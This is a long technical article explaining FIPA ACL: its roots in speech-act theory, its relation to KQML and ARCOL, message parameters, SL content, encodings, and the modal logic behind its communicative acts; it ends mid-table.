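# FIPA ACL: an agent communication language built on speech acts and modal logic

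## Where the language came from and what it is for

FIPA ACL is a standard language in which software agents exchange messages. An agent is a program that acts on its own behalf or a user's and deals with other such programs, some written by strangers. ACL stands for agent communication language, and FIPA for the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities that developed the language between 1997 and 2002. ("Physical" is in the name because FIPA originally meant to cover robots too.) With each message, an agent performs a communicative act, such as informing or requesting. FIPA's library defines 22 of these acts, each in both English and a formal logic of what agents believe and intend.

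The language addresses a problem that a shared data format does not solve. A trip-planning program that receives a well-formed record with a hotel, a date and a price can read every field but cannot tell whether the sender is offering the room or confirming a booking. A team that writes both programs can settle this in advance, but two firms that have never dealt with each other cannot. In its first call for proposals, FIPA (1996) complained that developers were building agent systems ad hoc, and pointed to travel as a market in which agents from different vendors would have to work together. In a later mission statement, FIPA (2001) said that it wanted to standardise what a communication means, whereas XML, the general-purpose markup format, standardises only the syntactic structure of documents.

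Programs could already run procedures on other machines through remote procedure calls or CORBA, a standard for using objects across a network. In *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou and Finin place agent languages a level above these techniques. Agents exchange propositions, rules and actions, and a message describes the state the sender wants, whereas a remote call names the procedure to run. This difference matters when the receiver is autonomous and decides whether and how to help.

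Here is a short message, modelled on an example in the *Communicative Act Library Specification* of FIPA (2002), with which agent i reports today's rain to agent j:

```
(inform
  :sender   (agent-identifier :name i)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name j))
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology weather-reports
  :content  "((raining today))")
```

The first word names the act. The content is a proposition in SL, FIPA's Semantic Language, and the ontology is the agreed vocabulary that defines `raining`. If agent i replaces only `inform` with `query-if`, the message becomes a question about the same proposition.

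### Saying as doing

The idea that a message is an action comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose lectures were published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. Austin observed that people do much more with sentences than describe the world. For example, someone who says "I promise to come" makes a promise by saying it. Austin distinguished three aspects of such an act, which Labrou and Finin (2000) explain in *Agent Communication Languages* with the sentence "Shut the door!" The locution is the physical utterance in its context, with a particular hearer and door. The illocution is what the speaker does in uttering it, which here is to convey the intention that the hearer close the door. The perlocution is the result, which here is that the hearer closes the door.

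A speaker controls the act performed in saying something (the illocution), but not its effect on the listener (the perlocution). FIPA kept this distinction. Each act in its library has a rational effect, which is the result for which a sender chooses the act, but sending the message does not guarantee that result. FIPA notes that some earlier work called the rational effect the perlocutionary effect.

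John Searle, in *Speech Acts* (1969), added the distinction between propositional content and illocutionary force that structures an agent message. "You will shut the door", "Will you shut the door?" and "Shut the door!" have the same content but differ in force. In the weather message, `inform` expresses the force and the `:content` parameter holds the proposition, so a designer can change either without changing the other.

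Searle also attached a sincerity condition to each kind of act. Someone who asserts something should believe it, and someone who promises something should intend to do it. He still counted a lie as an assertion, though a defective one. FIPA was stricter and wrote the condition into the definition of the act, so an agent that informs another of something it does not believe violates the standard. FIPA concedes in a footnote to the library that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but it puts such cases out of scope, which is a large exclusion for a language intended for commerce between strangers.

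In the 1970s Searle sorted illocutionary acts into five classes. FIPA's primitive acts, from which it builds all its other acts, fall into only two of these classes.

| Class | What the speaker does | Everyday example | Primitive acts in FIPA ACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertives | Represents something as true | "It is raining." | `inform`, `confirm`, `disconfirm` |
| Directives | Tries to get the hearer to act | "Shut the door!" | `request` |
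| Commissives | Takes on a future action | "I promise to come." | None |
| Expressives | Expresses an attitude to something | "Thank you." | None |
| Declarations | Makes something so by saying it | "The meeting is closed." | None |

Few designers will need the missing expressives, but the missing commissives are the most serious problem, because agents that trade need to make promises. The library does contain an act called `agree`, but FIPA defines it as a kind of `inform`. The sender only tells the receiver that it intends to perform the action once some condition holds. If the sender later drops that intention, it has broken no obligation under the definition, whereas a person who breaks a promise has. The lack of declarations causes a similar problem. An auctioneer agent cannot make a lot sold by declaring it sold. It can only inform the bidders that the lot is sold, and some rule outside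 the language has to make that true.

### From plans to KQML

In 1979, Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault published a theory that put Austin and Searle's philosophical account of speech acts into a form that a program could use. They treated a speech act like any other action in a planning program, with preconditions that must hold before the action and effects that hold after it. A planner could therefore work out whom to ask in the same way that it worked out how to move a block.

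The FIPA library illustrates the reasoning with a man named Harry who wants to have a barbecue. Harry needs to know whether it is raining, so he looks for an act that would help him find out, and asks Sally about the weather. Asking her whether she has bought Acme stock would be pointless, since no answer could serve his goal. Once he has asked about the weather, he can assume that Sally knows what he wants, but not that she will tell him, because she is independent and may be busy.

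A program that reasons this way needs an account of intention. Cohen and Hector Levesque gave one in 1990, in a logic where an intention is a goal that an agent keeps until it believes the goal has been achieved or is impossible to achieve. David Sadek of France Télécom developed a related logic in the early 1990s, and Labrou and Finin trace SL to both.

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a more practical project, the Knowledge Sharing Effort, which US government agencies, chiefly the defence research agency DARPA, began to fund in about 1990. The consortium's members, mostly AI researchers, wanted expert systems and databases to exchange information. They divided the job among three languages: KIF for stating propositions, Ontolingua for defining vocabularies, and KQML for expressing an agent's attitude to a proposition, such as asserting it or asking about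 it. They pictured every agent as a "virtual knowledge base" that others could query or update. In an example by Labrou and Finin, an agent sends an `ask-one` message with the content `(PRICE IBM ?price)` to an agent called `stock-server`, and receives a `tell` with the price 114 and a label that ties the answer to the question. A KQML implementation reads the content only to find where it ends, and does not interpret it.

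KQML's designers called its message types performatives, and FIPA ACL keeps that word for the parameter that names the act. *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification* (Labrou and Finin, 1997) lists 36 performatives, many of which have little to do with speech acts. For example, `next` and `rest` control the delivery of a long series of answers, while `register`, `broker-one` and `recruit-all` help agents find one another through special agents called facilitators. Even `sorry`, which means that the agent understood a message but has nothing more informative to offer in reply, is not an apology in Searle's sense.

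For its first few years KQML had only informal definitions, which critics found inadequate. One set of criticisms appears in the *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* by Sadek, Bretier and Panaget, the document that gave FIPA its alternative to KQML. In the 1993 KQML specification, `deny` indicates that the message embedded in it is not true of the sender. Following Cohen and Levesque, Sadek and colleagues ask whether an agent that denies a `tell` means that it never told, or that it no longer believes what it told. They also point out that an agent that receives a `delete-all` with a sufficiently general pattern should erase everything it knows, including its rules of reasoning. Behind the English definitions they could find only assertives and directives, and no commissives.

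This review is not neutral, because France Télécom was bidding to have its own language adopted. The bidders mention the formal semantics for KQML that Labrou had been publishing since 1994, but consider it insufficient. Their objections to `deny` and `delete-all` are still sound. Their complaint about commissives is weaker than it looks, because the remedy Sadek and colleagues offered was to let an agent inform others of its intentions. FIPA's `agree` has exactly this form, so the standard inherited the remedy's limits.

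### What FIPA took from each

The language in the bid was ARCOL, the communication language of ARTIMIS, a France Télécom system that held conversations with telephone users and could also talk to other programs. ARCOL starts with a handful of primitive acts and builds others by combining them, in sequence or as alternatives. A yes-or-no question, for example, is a request that the other agent either inform the asker that the proposition is true or inform the asker that it is false. KQML's `tell` and `insert` both reduce to `inform`. With `tell`, the sender informs the receiver that the sender believes a proposition. With `insert`, the sender informs the receiver that the sender intends the receiver to believe it.

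FIPA took the semantics of its language from ARCOL. In ARCOL, a sender can inform a receiver of a proposition only if the sender believes it and does not believe that the receiver already has an opinion on it. The aim is for the receiver to come to believe the proposition. The 2002 standard contains the same formula, along with ARCOL's formulas for `request`, `confirm` and `disconfirm` and much of the surrounding prose.

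FIPA ACL takes its syntax from KQML. It kept the Lisp-like brackets, the named parameters for sender, receiver, content, language and ontology, and the principle that the outer message should not depend on the language of the content. A programmer could therefore use much the same code to parse messages in either language. The meanings of the messages differ more, and Labrou and Finin judge an exact translation impossible in general. In their semantics for KQML, an agent may `tell` another something only if it knows that the other wants to know, which rules out unsolicited information. FIPA's `inform` has no such condition. FIPA also dropped KQML's acts for registering and for finding other agents. An agent that wants to register instead sends an ordinary `request` to perform a reserved action, and FIPA described these reserved actions only in natural language.

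The 2002 library leaves out the rules of cooperation that Sadek and colleagues had included in the French proposal. The most basic rule required an agent to adopt another's intention whenever it recognised that intention and had no objection. Without a rule like this, they argued, nothing requires an agent to react to a question, even one it fully understands. FIPA's library lets the receiver ignore a request. The standard relies instead on interaction protocols, which are fixed patterns that specify which messages may follow which, although ARTIMIS had worked without predetermined patterns.

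The choice of ARCOL was also hard to reconcile with one of FIPA's own principles. In its first call, FIPA had promised to standardise the external behaviour of systems and leave their internal workings alone, but ARCOL's definitions refer to what goes on inside an agent. The 2002 library states that the model does not prescribe a design. A goal may be stored in an explicit data structure or merely be implicit in how a simple Java program is written. This keeps the standard open to many kinds of agent, but it also makes it hard to establish from outside whether an agent believes what it asserts. FIPA acknowledged that it had not solved the problem of testing for conformance.

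### From first call to inactive standard

FIPA says it was established in August 1996, as a non-profit organisation registered in Geneva. It issued its first call for proposals from Tokyo that October. The call named four applications as sources of requirements: personal assistants, travel, audio-visual entertainment and telecommunications network management. Proposals were due on 10 January 1997, and the final specification was due that October. FIPA had announced that it would as a rule select and adapt existing technology, and the schedule left little time to develop anything new. FIPA (1998) later described this one-year cycle as its normal procedure, with a second year for field trials and corrections.

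The result, FIPA 97, had seven parts and covered agent communication, agent management and links between agents and other software. By 2000 BT, Siemens and the Italian laboratory CSELT, among others, had built platforms for running FIPA agents, and Labrou and Finin report successful demonstrations of interoperability. Having several platforms mattered because, according to FIPA's *Standard Status* (2001), a specification could become a Standard only after successful implementation on more than one. The library of communicative acts became a Standard on 3 December 2002. FIPA had 56 members in June 2002.

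FIPA's members voted unanimously in March 2005 to join the IEEE Computer Society, and on 8 June the IEEE accepted FIPA as its eleventh standards committee, according to FIPA's home page. This did not make FIPA's specifications IEEE Standards. Huget (2012), in *FIPA wants you!*, was still appealing on a mailing list for members to take on the "significant effort" of upgrading them. On a version of the home page with a 2022 copyright notice, FIPA is described as "currently not active" and its specifications as open to all. FIPA is missing from the IEEE Computer Society's 2024 list of standards committees and from the twenty active committees named on a later page, which gives the society's officers for 2026.

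The 2002 texts therefore remain current, with no active committee to revise them. This gives implementers a fixed target but leaves errors uncorrected, such as a parameter spelt `:langage` in one of the library's examples.

An agent that uses the language works on several layers at once. At the bottom, a transport service such as HTTP carries data between machines. The message layer holds the parameters, which identify the sender and receiver and specify how to interpret the rest of the message. The communicative act determines what the message does, and the content, written in SL or another language, expresses what the message is about. Above the individual message, the interaction protocol determines which acts may come next.

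## Writing a message: parameters, content and encoding

Suppose agent i runs a warehouse and wants agent j, a courier, to deliver a box. FIPA's *ACL Message Structure Specification* (2002) defines 13 message parameters and requires only the performative. `(request)` is therefore a legal message, but it is useless without a receiver or content. The message below extends an example in FIPA's library of acts and uses ten parameters.

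```
(request
  :sender          (agent-identifier :name i)
  :receiver        (set (agent-identifier :name j))
  :language        fipa-sl
  :ontology        warehouse
  :content         "((action (agent-identifier :name j)
                      (deliver box017 (loc 12 19))))"
  :conversation-id i-42
  :protocol        fipa-request
  :reply-with      order567
  :reply-by        20021203T170000000Z)
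```

Three parameters identify the participants. `:sender` names the agent that performs the act. Agent i may leave it out to remain anonymous, but j then has no address for a reply. `:receiver` takes one name or a set of names. The sender of a multicast, a message to several agents, intends it for each of them, so an agent that sends an `inform` to three others intends all three to believe its content. Requests are harder to multicast because an action expression names the agent that should act. If i added a second courier to `:receiver`, that courier would get a request for j to make the delivery. Agent i may omit `:receiver` only if the context reliably identifies the recipient, or in special cases such as a message embedded in another for forwarding. `:reply-to` directs the rest of the exchange to a different agent, such as a clerk that keeps the delivery records.

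`:content` holds what the sender is requesting, and `:language` and `:ontology` identify the content's language and vocabulary. If that language can be encoded in several ways, `:encoding` specifies which one the sender used. Agent i has left it out, so the envelope, the outer wrapper with the delivery details, has to specify the encoding. Some acts need no explicit content. In a `cancel`, for example, the conversation identifier may be enough to show what the sender no longer wants.

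The last five parameters control the conversation. `:protocol` names the interaction protocol that the message belongs to. `:conversation-id` has the same value in every message of a conversation. FIPA requires this value to be globally unique and suggests joining the sender's name to a running number, as in `i-42`. `:reply-with` labels a single message, and j copies that label into `:in-reply-to` when it answers. If i asks j two questions in one conversation, both answers carry `i-42`, and only `:in-reply-to` shows which answer belongs to which question. `:reply-by` gives the time by which i would like a reply, according to the clock on i's platform.

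FIPA lets implementers decide how an agent recognises a reply, so an agent that deals with unfamiliar agents should send both a `:reply-with` and a `:conversation-id`, and copy both values back when it replies. The library's version of this delivery request has a `:reply-with` but no `:conversation-id`, which breaks the rule that whoever starts a protocol must supply a conversation identifier. FIPA added that rule to the message specification in October 2002, two months before both documents became Standards.

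Agents may omit other parameters when the context supplies their values. In one of the library's examples, agent i asks agent j in SL who the British Prime Minister is, and j's reply has no `:language`, presumably because i can guess that j has answered in the same language. However, FIPA specifies no mechanism for working out missing values and warns that implementations that omit parameters may not interoperate. Two programs from one team can safely omit parameters to save space, but an agent that will talk to other teams' agents should include every parameter it can.

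A team can also add its own parameters if their names begin with `X-`, as in `:X-priority`. A compliant agent need not interpret them in any particular way, so they are unsuitable for information the receiver must know.

### Writing the content in SL

Each act requires a particular type of content. The examples in this table shorten `(agent-identifier :name j)` to `j`.

| Type of content | Acts that use it | Example in SL |
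|---|---|---|
| Proposition | `inform`, `confirm`, `disconfirm`, `query-if` | `(raining today)` |
| Action expression | `request`, `cancel` | `(action j (deliver box017 (loc 12 19)))` |
| Referential expression | `query-ref`, `inform-ref` | `(iota ?x (UKPrimeMinister ?x))` |
| Action expression and proposition | `agree`, `propose`, `failure` | `(action j (open "foo.txt")) (error-message "No such file")` |
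| Action expression and referential expression | `cfp` (call for proposals) | `(action j (sell plum 50)) (any ?x (= (price plum) ?x))` |

SL, like Lisp, puts the operator first and encloses each expression in brackets. The content is always a list because some acts need two expressions, so even a single expression has double brackets, as in `((raining today))`.

An action expression pairs an agent with something for it to do, and is neither true nor false. The operator `done` turns it into the proposition that the action has taken place, so after the delivery j can send an `inform` with the content `((done (action j (deliver box017 (loc 12 19)))))`. The operator `feasible` turns it into the proposition that the action is possible. The connectives `not`, `and`, `or`, `implies` and `equiv` combine propositions, and `forall` and `exists` quantify over variables in them. SL also has operators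 for belief, uncertainty and intention, which the next section explains.

To ask who or how much, an agent needs an expression that picks out an object by description. SL has three operators for this purpose, and each takes a variable, marked with `?`, and a condition. With `iota`, the expression refers to the only object that meets the condition, such as the current Prime Minister. With `any`, one suitable object is enough. In FIPA's library, an agent calls for proposals to sell 50 boxes of plums at any price below 10:

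```
(any ?x (and (= (price plum) ?x) (< ?x 10)))
```

An `all` expression refers to the set of all objects that meet the condition, such as every agent registered as a video-on-demand server. If plums have several prices, an `iota` expression refers to nothing, an `any` expression allows the receiver to pick one price, and an `all` expression refers to the set of all the prices.

Quotation marks often cause trouble because the string format wraps SL content in them, and any quotation mark inside the content needs a backslash before it. FIPA's example of `propagate` omits the backslashes around the word "SF", and a strict parser would end the content there. *Simplified FIPA SL grammar* (Nowostawski, 2001) describes its grammar as a superset of SL, but the rule for propositions has no entry for `and`, so a parser built from it would reject the call for plums. The grammar also swaps the labels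 of `;`, which in SL means that one action follows another, and `|`, which means a choice between actions. A program that relied on the swapped labels would perform both actions when the sender had offered a choice.

### Smaller versions of SL, and the alternatives

Full SL adds belief and intention to first-order logic, and even in first-order logic no program can decide in every case whether one formula follows from others. FIPA therefore defined three restricted fragments of SL, and the sender names the one it is using in the `:language` parameter.

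| Fragment | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Actions, their completion and results, simple propositions | Connectives, quantifiers, belief and intention, referential expressions |
| SL1 | SL0 with `not`, `and` and `or` | Quantifiers, belief and intention, referential expressions |
| SL2 | Also quantifiers, belief and intention, and `iota`, `any` and `all` | Free placement of quantifiers |

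SL0 keeps a receiver's parser simple, and SL1 stays within propositional logic, where a program can always check whether a conclusion follows. SL2 restricts where quantifiers can appear, which is meant to keep that check decidable. The delivery request fits in SL0, but the call for plums needs SL2.

SL0 was the safest choice for reaching unknown agents. *Review of Content Languages Suitable for Agent-Agent Communication* (Botelho, Willmott and colleagues, 2002) lists four platforms with full SL in Agentcities, a European project on agent services, and reports that all the others supported at least SL0. It also notes that extending a parser from SL0 to full SL requires handling variables and much deeper parse trees.

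FIPA does not require agents to use SL. Its list of content languages (FIPA, 2001) also includes KIF, which KQML's designers had intended for propositions; RDF, the web's format for describing resources; and CCL, a language for choices under constraints. Some of the library's examples use the programming language Prolog. The web page *Content*, part of a list of requirements for agent languages, explains that a single content language would let the designers define fewer communicative acts, because the content could carry more of the information. However, every application would then have to adopt that language.

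To support all of FIPA's acts, a content language must be able to express propositions, actions and references to objects. Botelho and colleagues tested five candidates on sentences and phrases such as "Cats are animals", "You making the tea" and "All red things". SL could represent most of them. KIF handled propositions equally well but had no built-in notion of action, belief or intention, and its parsers appeared to have fallen into disuse. Prolog could parse every kind of expression that SL allows, but the meaning of an expression sometimes depends on the act that contains it. For example, `cold(X)` means "Is something cold?" in a question but "Everything is cold" in an assertion. With DAML+OIL, an ontology language built on RDF, an agent could state that red things exist but could not refer to them, and so could not ask for a list of them.

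The project chose KIF, SL or both. This is a modest endorsement of SL, because the reviewers mainly compared what each language could express. They found no finished program that could reason in SL and no editor for writing it, and they remarked that the FIPA community "does not like it particularly".

### The ontology is only a name

None of these languages defines `deliver` or `loc`. The line `:ontology warehouse` names a vocabulary that should define them, but the message does not include it. FIPA reserves no values for the `:ontology` parameter, and its message specification has no procedure for checking that two agents use the same definitions for the same name.

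Suppose i's developers use `(loc 12 19)` for an aisle and a shelf, while j's developers use it for coordinates on a city map. Both programs parse the message without error, but the box goes to the wrong place. The developers have to agree on definitions beforehand, outside the language. Even that may not be enough, because FIPA leaves the receiver to interpret the content, and a description such as "the price of plums" can refer to different things for the two agents.

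### Turning the message into bytes

The 13 parameters are independent of any file format. FIPA (2000) registered three representations: the string format used in the examples here, an XML format and a bit-efficient format for slow connections. In the bit-efficient format, which FIPA (2001) published as an experimental specification, a single byte replaces the name of each standard act and parameter. The opening of the delivery request, `(request :sender (agent-identifier :name i)`, takes up 43 characters as a string but only nine bytes in this format:

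```
FA 10 13 02 02 10 69 00 01
```

`FA` identifies the format, `10` means version 1.0, `13` means `request`, and the first `02` means `:sender`. The second `02` starts the agent identifier. The next `10` marks the start of a word, `69` is the letter i, `00` ends the word, and `01` ends the identifier.

Sender and receiver can save more space by keeping a code table that numbers the strings that have already occurred. The sender then transmits a short number in place of a repeated string. The two agents must first agree on the size of the table, a step FIPA left out of the specification. The format does not compress the content itself.

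Helin and Laukkanen measured the size of messages in all three formats, without code tables, in *Efficient Agent Communication in Wireless Environments*. The last column below converts their largest result into sending time at 9,600 bits per second, the speed of the slowest link they simulated, and ignores transport protocol overhead.

| Format | Smallest test | Largest test | Sending time, largest test |
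|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-efficient | 161 bytes | 2,339 bytes | 1.9 seconds |
| String | 339 bytes | 4,613 bytes | 3.8 seconds |
| XML | 626 bytes | 8,344 bytes | 7.0 seconds |

A code table with 256 entries further reduced the largest bit-efficient result to 1,063 bytes, but made no difference to the smallest, which had nothing to reuse. Parsing the largest set of messages on a 366 MHz laptop took 49 milliseconds in the bit-efficient format and 126 milliseconds in the string format. Part of this difference is due to the parser rather than the format, because Helin and Laukkanen wrote the bit-efficient parser themselves and designed it to reuse memory. They did not time XML because they considered its parsers too experimental.

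Long content has to be compressed separately. General-purpose compression cut one SL expression from 682 to 378 bytes, but a short one grew from 222 to 224. FIPA defines no compressed form of SL, so the sender and receiver would have to agree on a method between themselves.

For short messages, the time needed to open a connection matters more than the choice of format. On a link with a delay of 300 milliseconds in each direction, opening a connection takes about 600 milliseconds, and FIPA's HTTP transport needs two connections for a question and its answer. Switching the smallest message from the string format to the bit-efficient one saves only about 150 milliseconds at 9,600 bits per second. At a million bits per second, the switch saves less than 20 milliseconds of sending time even in the largest test. At that speed, a developer loses little by choosing the string format, which people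 can read.

### When the receiver does not understand

An agent that cannot process a message can reply with `not-understood`, the only act that FIPA requires every compliant agent to implement. The content consists of the message at issue, written as an action of its sender, and a proposition that gives the reason. If j does not know the ontology `warehouse`, it can answer as follows:

```
(not-understood
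  :sender          (agent-identifier :name j)
  :receiver        (set (agent-identifier :name i))
  :language        fipa-sl
  :conversation-id i-42
  :protocol        fipa-request
  :in-reply-to     order567
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name i)
        (request
          :sender   (agent-identifier :name i)
          :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name j))
          :language fipa-sl
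          :ontology warehouse
          :content  \"((action (agent-identifier :name j)
                       (deliver box017 (loc 12 19))))\"))
      (unknown (ontology \"warehouse\")))")
```

The reply also means that j has not acted on the request, so i can look for another courier without risking two deliveries.

Another common fault is content of the wrong type, such as an `inform` that contains the action of delivering a box instead of the proposition that the delivery is done. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* describes an extension to JADE, a Java platform for agents, that checks messages for this fault and refuses to send any that have it. If such a message is sent anyway, the receiver can return it with the reason `(error \"inform needs a proposition\")`. FIPA allows plain text in SL only inside a predicate like `error`, which the replying agent's ontology must define.

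The third fault is a misspelt value. FIPA's example of `propagate` gives the protocol as `fipa-reqest`, and an agent that received this message could reply with the reason `(unknown (protocol \"fipa-reqest\"))`.

In all three cases the explanation depends on a vocabulary that FIPA does not guarantee the other agent will understand. An agent that does not recognize the predicate `unknown` still learns from the performative that its message failed, but a developer may have to read the log to find out why.

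## Reading the formal definitions: belief, uncertainty, goals and actions

A message can be well formed and still break the standard, because FIPA also defines what the sender must believe when it sends one. The library gives this formal definition of `inform`:

```
<i, inform (j, φ)>
  FP: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
  RE: Bⱼφ
```

The first line names the act, in which agent i informs agent j of φ. Here φ stands for any proposition, while p stands for a particular one. FP is the feasibility precondition, which must hold for i to perform the act properly. RE is the rational effect, the result i chooses the act to achieve. The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and ⇒ mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", ⇔ means "exactly when", ∃x means "there is an x such that", and ≡ introduces a definition. The remaining symbols are modal operators, which turn a proposition into a statement about an agent's attitude to it.

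FIPA explains these operators in an annex that developers have to treat as binding. The definitions of the acts are binding, and the formulas in the body of the library use `Bif` and `Uif`, which only the annex defines. The annex is labelled inconsistently. Its title is "Informative Annex A", but its opening paragraph calls it normative, meaning that conforming agents must obey it, and then allows readers to treat it as informative because it supposedly adds nothing new. For the details of the logic, the annex cites Sadek's 1991 doctoral thesis, which is in French.

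### Belief and possible worlds

`Bᵢp` means that agent i believes p. Logicians explain this operator with possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. Agent i believes p if p is true in every world that i considers possible.

Suppose it is a dry day and the road to the warehouse is open, but agent i has read an outdated weather report.

| World | Weather | Road | Does i consider it possible? |
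|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | Closed | Yes |
| 2 | Rain | Open | Yes |
| 3 (the actual world) | Dry | Open | No |

It rains in both of the worlds that agent i considers possible, so i believes that it is raining. The road is closed in one and open in the other, so i believes neither that it is closed nor that it is open. Agent i is wrong about the weather because it is not raining in the actual world, which i has excluded. The logic permits this because B stands for belief, not knowledge.

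FIPA requires belief to obey a system called KD45, named after its four axioms.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| K | `Bᵢφ ∧ Bᵢ(φ ⇒ ψ) ⇒ Bᵢψ` | Agent i believes whatever follows from its beliefs |
| D | `Bᵢφ ⇒ ¬Bᵢ¬φ` | It never believes both a proposition and its negation |
| 4 | `Bᵢφ ⇒ BᵢBᵢφ` | If it believes something, it believes that it does |
| 5 | `¬Bᵢφ ⇒ Bᵢ¬Bᵢφ` | If it does not believe something, it believes that it does not |

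Axiom D holds as long as i considers at least one world possible, because no single world is both rainy and dry. Axioms 4 and 5 depend on what i would consider possible in each world. If i would consider worlds 1 and 2 possible whichever world was actual, it has the same beliefs in both and is right about its own beliefs. If instead it would consider only world 1 possible in world 1, it would believe that the road is closed in world 1 but not in world 2. In the actual world, i does not believe that the road is closed but cannot tell that it lacks this belief, so axiom 5 excludes this model.

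FIPA assumes that an agent is aware of all its own attitudes. If φ describes an attitude of agent i, then `φ ⇔ Bᵢφ`, so i intends something exactly when it believes that it intends it. This rule shortens some formulas in the library. For example, FIPA defines `cancel` as i telling j that i does not intend an action a. An agent must believe what it tells another, so the precondition would normally begin with `Bᵢ¬Iᵢ Done(a)`. FIPA writes only `¬Iᵢ Done(a)` because the two are equivalent.

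### Five positions toward a proposition

`Uᵢp` means that i is uncertain about p but thinks p more likely than its negation. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "uncertain", which also covers having no idea either way. An agent that puts the chance of rain at 60% is in the state `Uᵢ(raining)`, and so is one that puts it at 95%. At exactly 50%, an agent is in neither `Uᵢ(raining)` nor `Uᵢ¬(raining)`. The annex gives no method for working out likelihoods.

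An agent cannot both believe p and be uncertain about it. To be uncertain, it must consider some world possible in which p is false, and an agent that believes p has excluded all such worlds. Axiom D prevents it from believing both p and its negation, and p cannot be both more and less likely than its negation. An agent is therefore always in exactly one of five positions:

| Formula | Agent i's position | Example: "The road is open" |
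|---|---|---|
| `Bᵢp` | Believes p | "It is open." |
| `Uᵢp` | Thinks p likelier | "It is probably open." |
| None of the other four | Has no attitude | "I have no idea." |
| `Uᵢ¬p` | Thinks the negation likelier | "It is probably closed." |
| `Bᵢ¬p` | Believes the negation | "It is closed." |

In the three-world model, agent i's view of whether the road is open depends on how likely it thinks world 1 is compared with world 2. If it thinks world 2 is more likely, it thinks the road is probably open.

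When a proposition is about i's own attitudes, i either believes it or believes its negation. If i intends to make a delivery, it believes that it has this intention, and if it has no such intention, it believes that it has none. France Telecom's *Model and method for using an interactive rational agent*, the patent on the ARTIMIS system, accordingly states that an agent cannot be uncertain of its own mental attitudes.

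Two abbreviations each cover a pair of these positions. `Bifᵢφ` means that i believes φ or believes its negation, and `Uifᵢφ` means that i thinks one of the two is more likely. The precondition of `inform` is that agent i believes φ and does not believe that j already has a belief or a leaning about φ. The second condition has the form `¬Bᵢ(…)`, so i meets it even with no opinion about j's state of mind, whereas `Bᵢ¬(…)` would require i to believe that j has no view.

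FIPA's prose uses "knowledge" to mean "believes or is uncertain of", so an agent can have "knowledge" of something that it only thinks is likely and that may be false.

`Bref` and `Uref` do the same for questions that ask who, what or how much. Their definitions use the operator ι, which is SL's `iota` and means "the only object such that":

```
Brefᵢ ιx δ(x)  ≡  (∃y) Bᵢ(ιx δ(x) = y)
```

If δ(x) means "x is the price of plums", then `Brefᵢ ιx δ(x)` means that there is some value that i believes to be the price, so plums have the same price in every world that i considers possible. If the `∃y` came after the `Bᵢ`, the formula would mean only that i believes plums have a price, which could be 8 in one of those worlds and 9 in another. `Uref` has the same form with U in place of B, and means that there is some value that i thinks is likely to be the price.

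### Choice, persistent goals and intention

The third basic operator is C, for choice. FIPA reads `Cᵢp` as "i desires that p currently holds". *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, a set of course slides by Herzig and Lorini (2009), explains choice in terms of worlds. An agent prefers some of the worlds it considers possible, and it chooses whatever is true in all the worlds it prefers. If agent i prefers world 2, where the road is open and it is raining, it chooses both the open road and the rain. It counts as choosing rain even if it would much rather have sun, because it considers no sunny world possible and, in this logic, an agent chooses everything it believes.

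C is therefore a poor match for wanting, and it is used mainly to define two stronger notions. An agent has a persistent goal, written `PGᵢp`, if it has p as a goal and keeps it until it believes that p is achieved or unachievable. An intention, `Iᵢp`, is a persistent goal that also requires the agent to act. For example, an agent can have a persistent goal that the rain stop without doing anything about it, but an agent that intends a box to reach a customer has to plan how to get it there.

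An agent cannot intend something it already believes to be true, which FIPA writes as `Iᵢφ ⇒ ¬Bᵢφ`. It also does not necessarily intend every consequence of what it intends. In France Telecom's example, an agent may intend to connect to a network, knowing this can help clog it, without intending to clog it.

Intentions also do not combine as beliefs do. An agent that believes p and believes q believes "p and q". According to Herzig and Lorini, an agent can intend to be in Bordeaux and intend to be in Frankfurt without intending to be in both at once, because it can go to one and then the other.

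### Actions

The letter a stands for an action expression, which describes one or more events, joined where necessary by SL's `;` for a sequence and `|` for a choice of exactly one. These operators make statements about actions:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Feasible(a, p)` | Action a can take place, and if it does, p will be true just afterwards |
| `Done(a, p)` | Action a has just taken place, and p was true just before it |
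| `Agent(i, a)` | Agent i is the only one that ever performs the actions in a |
| `Single(a)` | The expression a is not a sequence |

The second part of `Done` describes the time before the action, which is easy to misread because the second part of `Feasible` describes the time after. For example, when agent i agrees to make a delivery, it informs agent j that `Iᵢ Done(<i, deliver>, φ)`. If φ is "the customer is at home", i intends to deliver once the customer is at home, not to bring the customer home by delivering.

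When only the action matters, FIPA shortens the formulas to `Feasible(a)` and `Done(a)`. `Possible(φ)` means that some action could take place after which φ would be true. `Enables(e, φ)` means that φ was false just before event e and is true now. `Enables` appears in the definition of `subscribe`, where a change in the world triggers a new message.

### Preconditions and effects

FIPA divides feasibility preconditions into two groups. Ability preconditions, such as the sincerity condition on assertions, determine whether the agent can perform the act. Context-relevance preconditions determine whether the act serves a purpose in the circumstances. FIPA gives the example of an agent that could make a promise but believes that the other agent does not need the promised action. FIPA relates the context-relevance preconditions to two of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for speakers, which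 are to give the right amount of information and to be relevant.

The formulas do not label which preconditions concern ability and which concern relevance. In `inform`, `Bᵢφ` is the ability precondition, and the rest of the line concerns relevance. An agent that violates the ability precondition is insincere, while one that violates only the relevance condition sends an honest but redundant message. A program can transmit a message whether or not its preconditions hold, so "ability" here does not mean the ability to transmit.

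Agents use the rational effect for planning, as in the example of Harry's barbecue. An agent that intends j to believe φ can search the library for an act with the effect `Bⱼφ`, then check that act's preconditions.

Some definitions refer to the preconditions of another act a, written `FP(a)`, or to its effect, written `RE(a)`. `FP(a)[i\j]` stands for the part of a's preconditions that concerns i's own attitudes. It appears in the definition of `request`, where i asks j to perform a.

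### A nested formula, piece by piece

Operators can stand inside one another to any depth. The annex gives this example:

```
Uᵢ Bⱼ Iⱼ Done(a, Bᵢp)
```

It is best to read it from left to right and give each operator its own clause.

| Piece | Reading |
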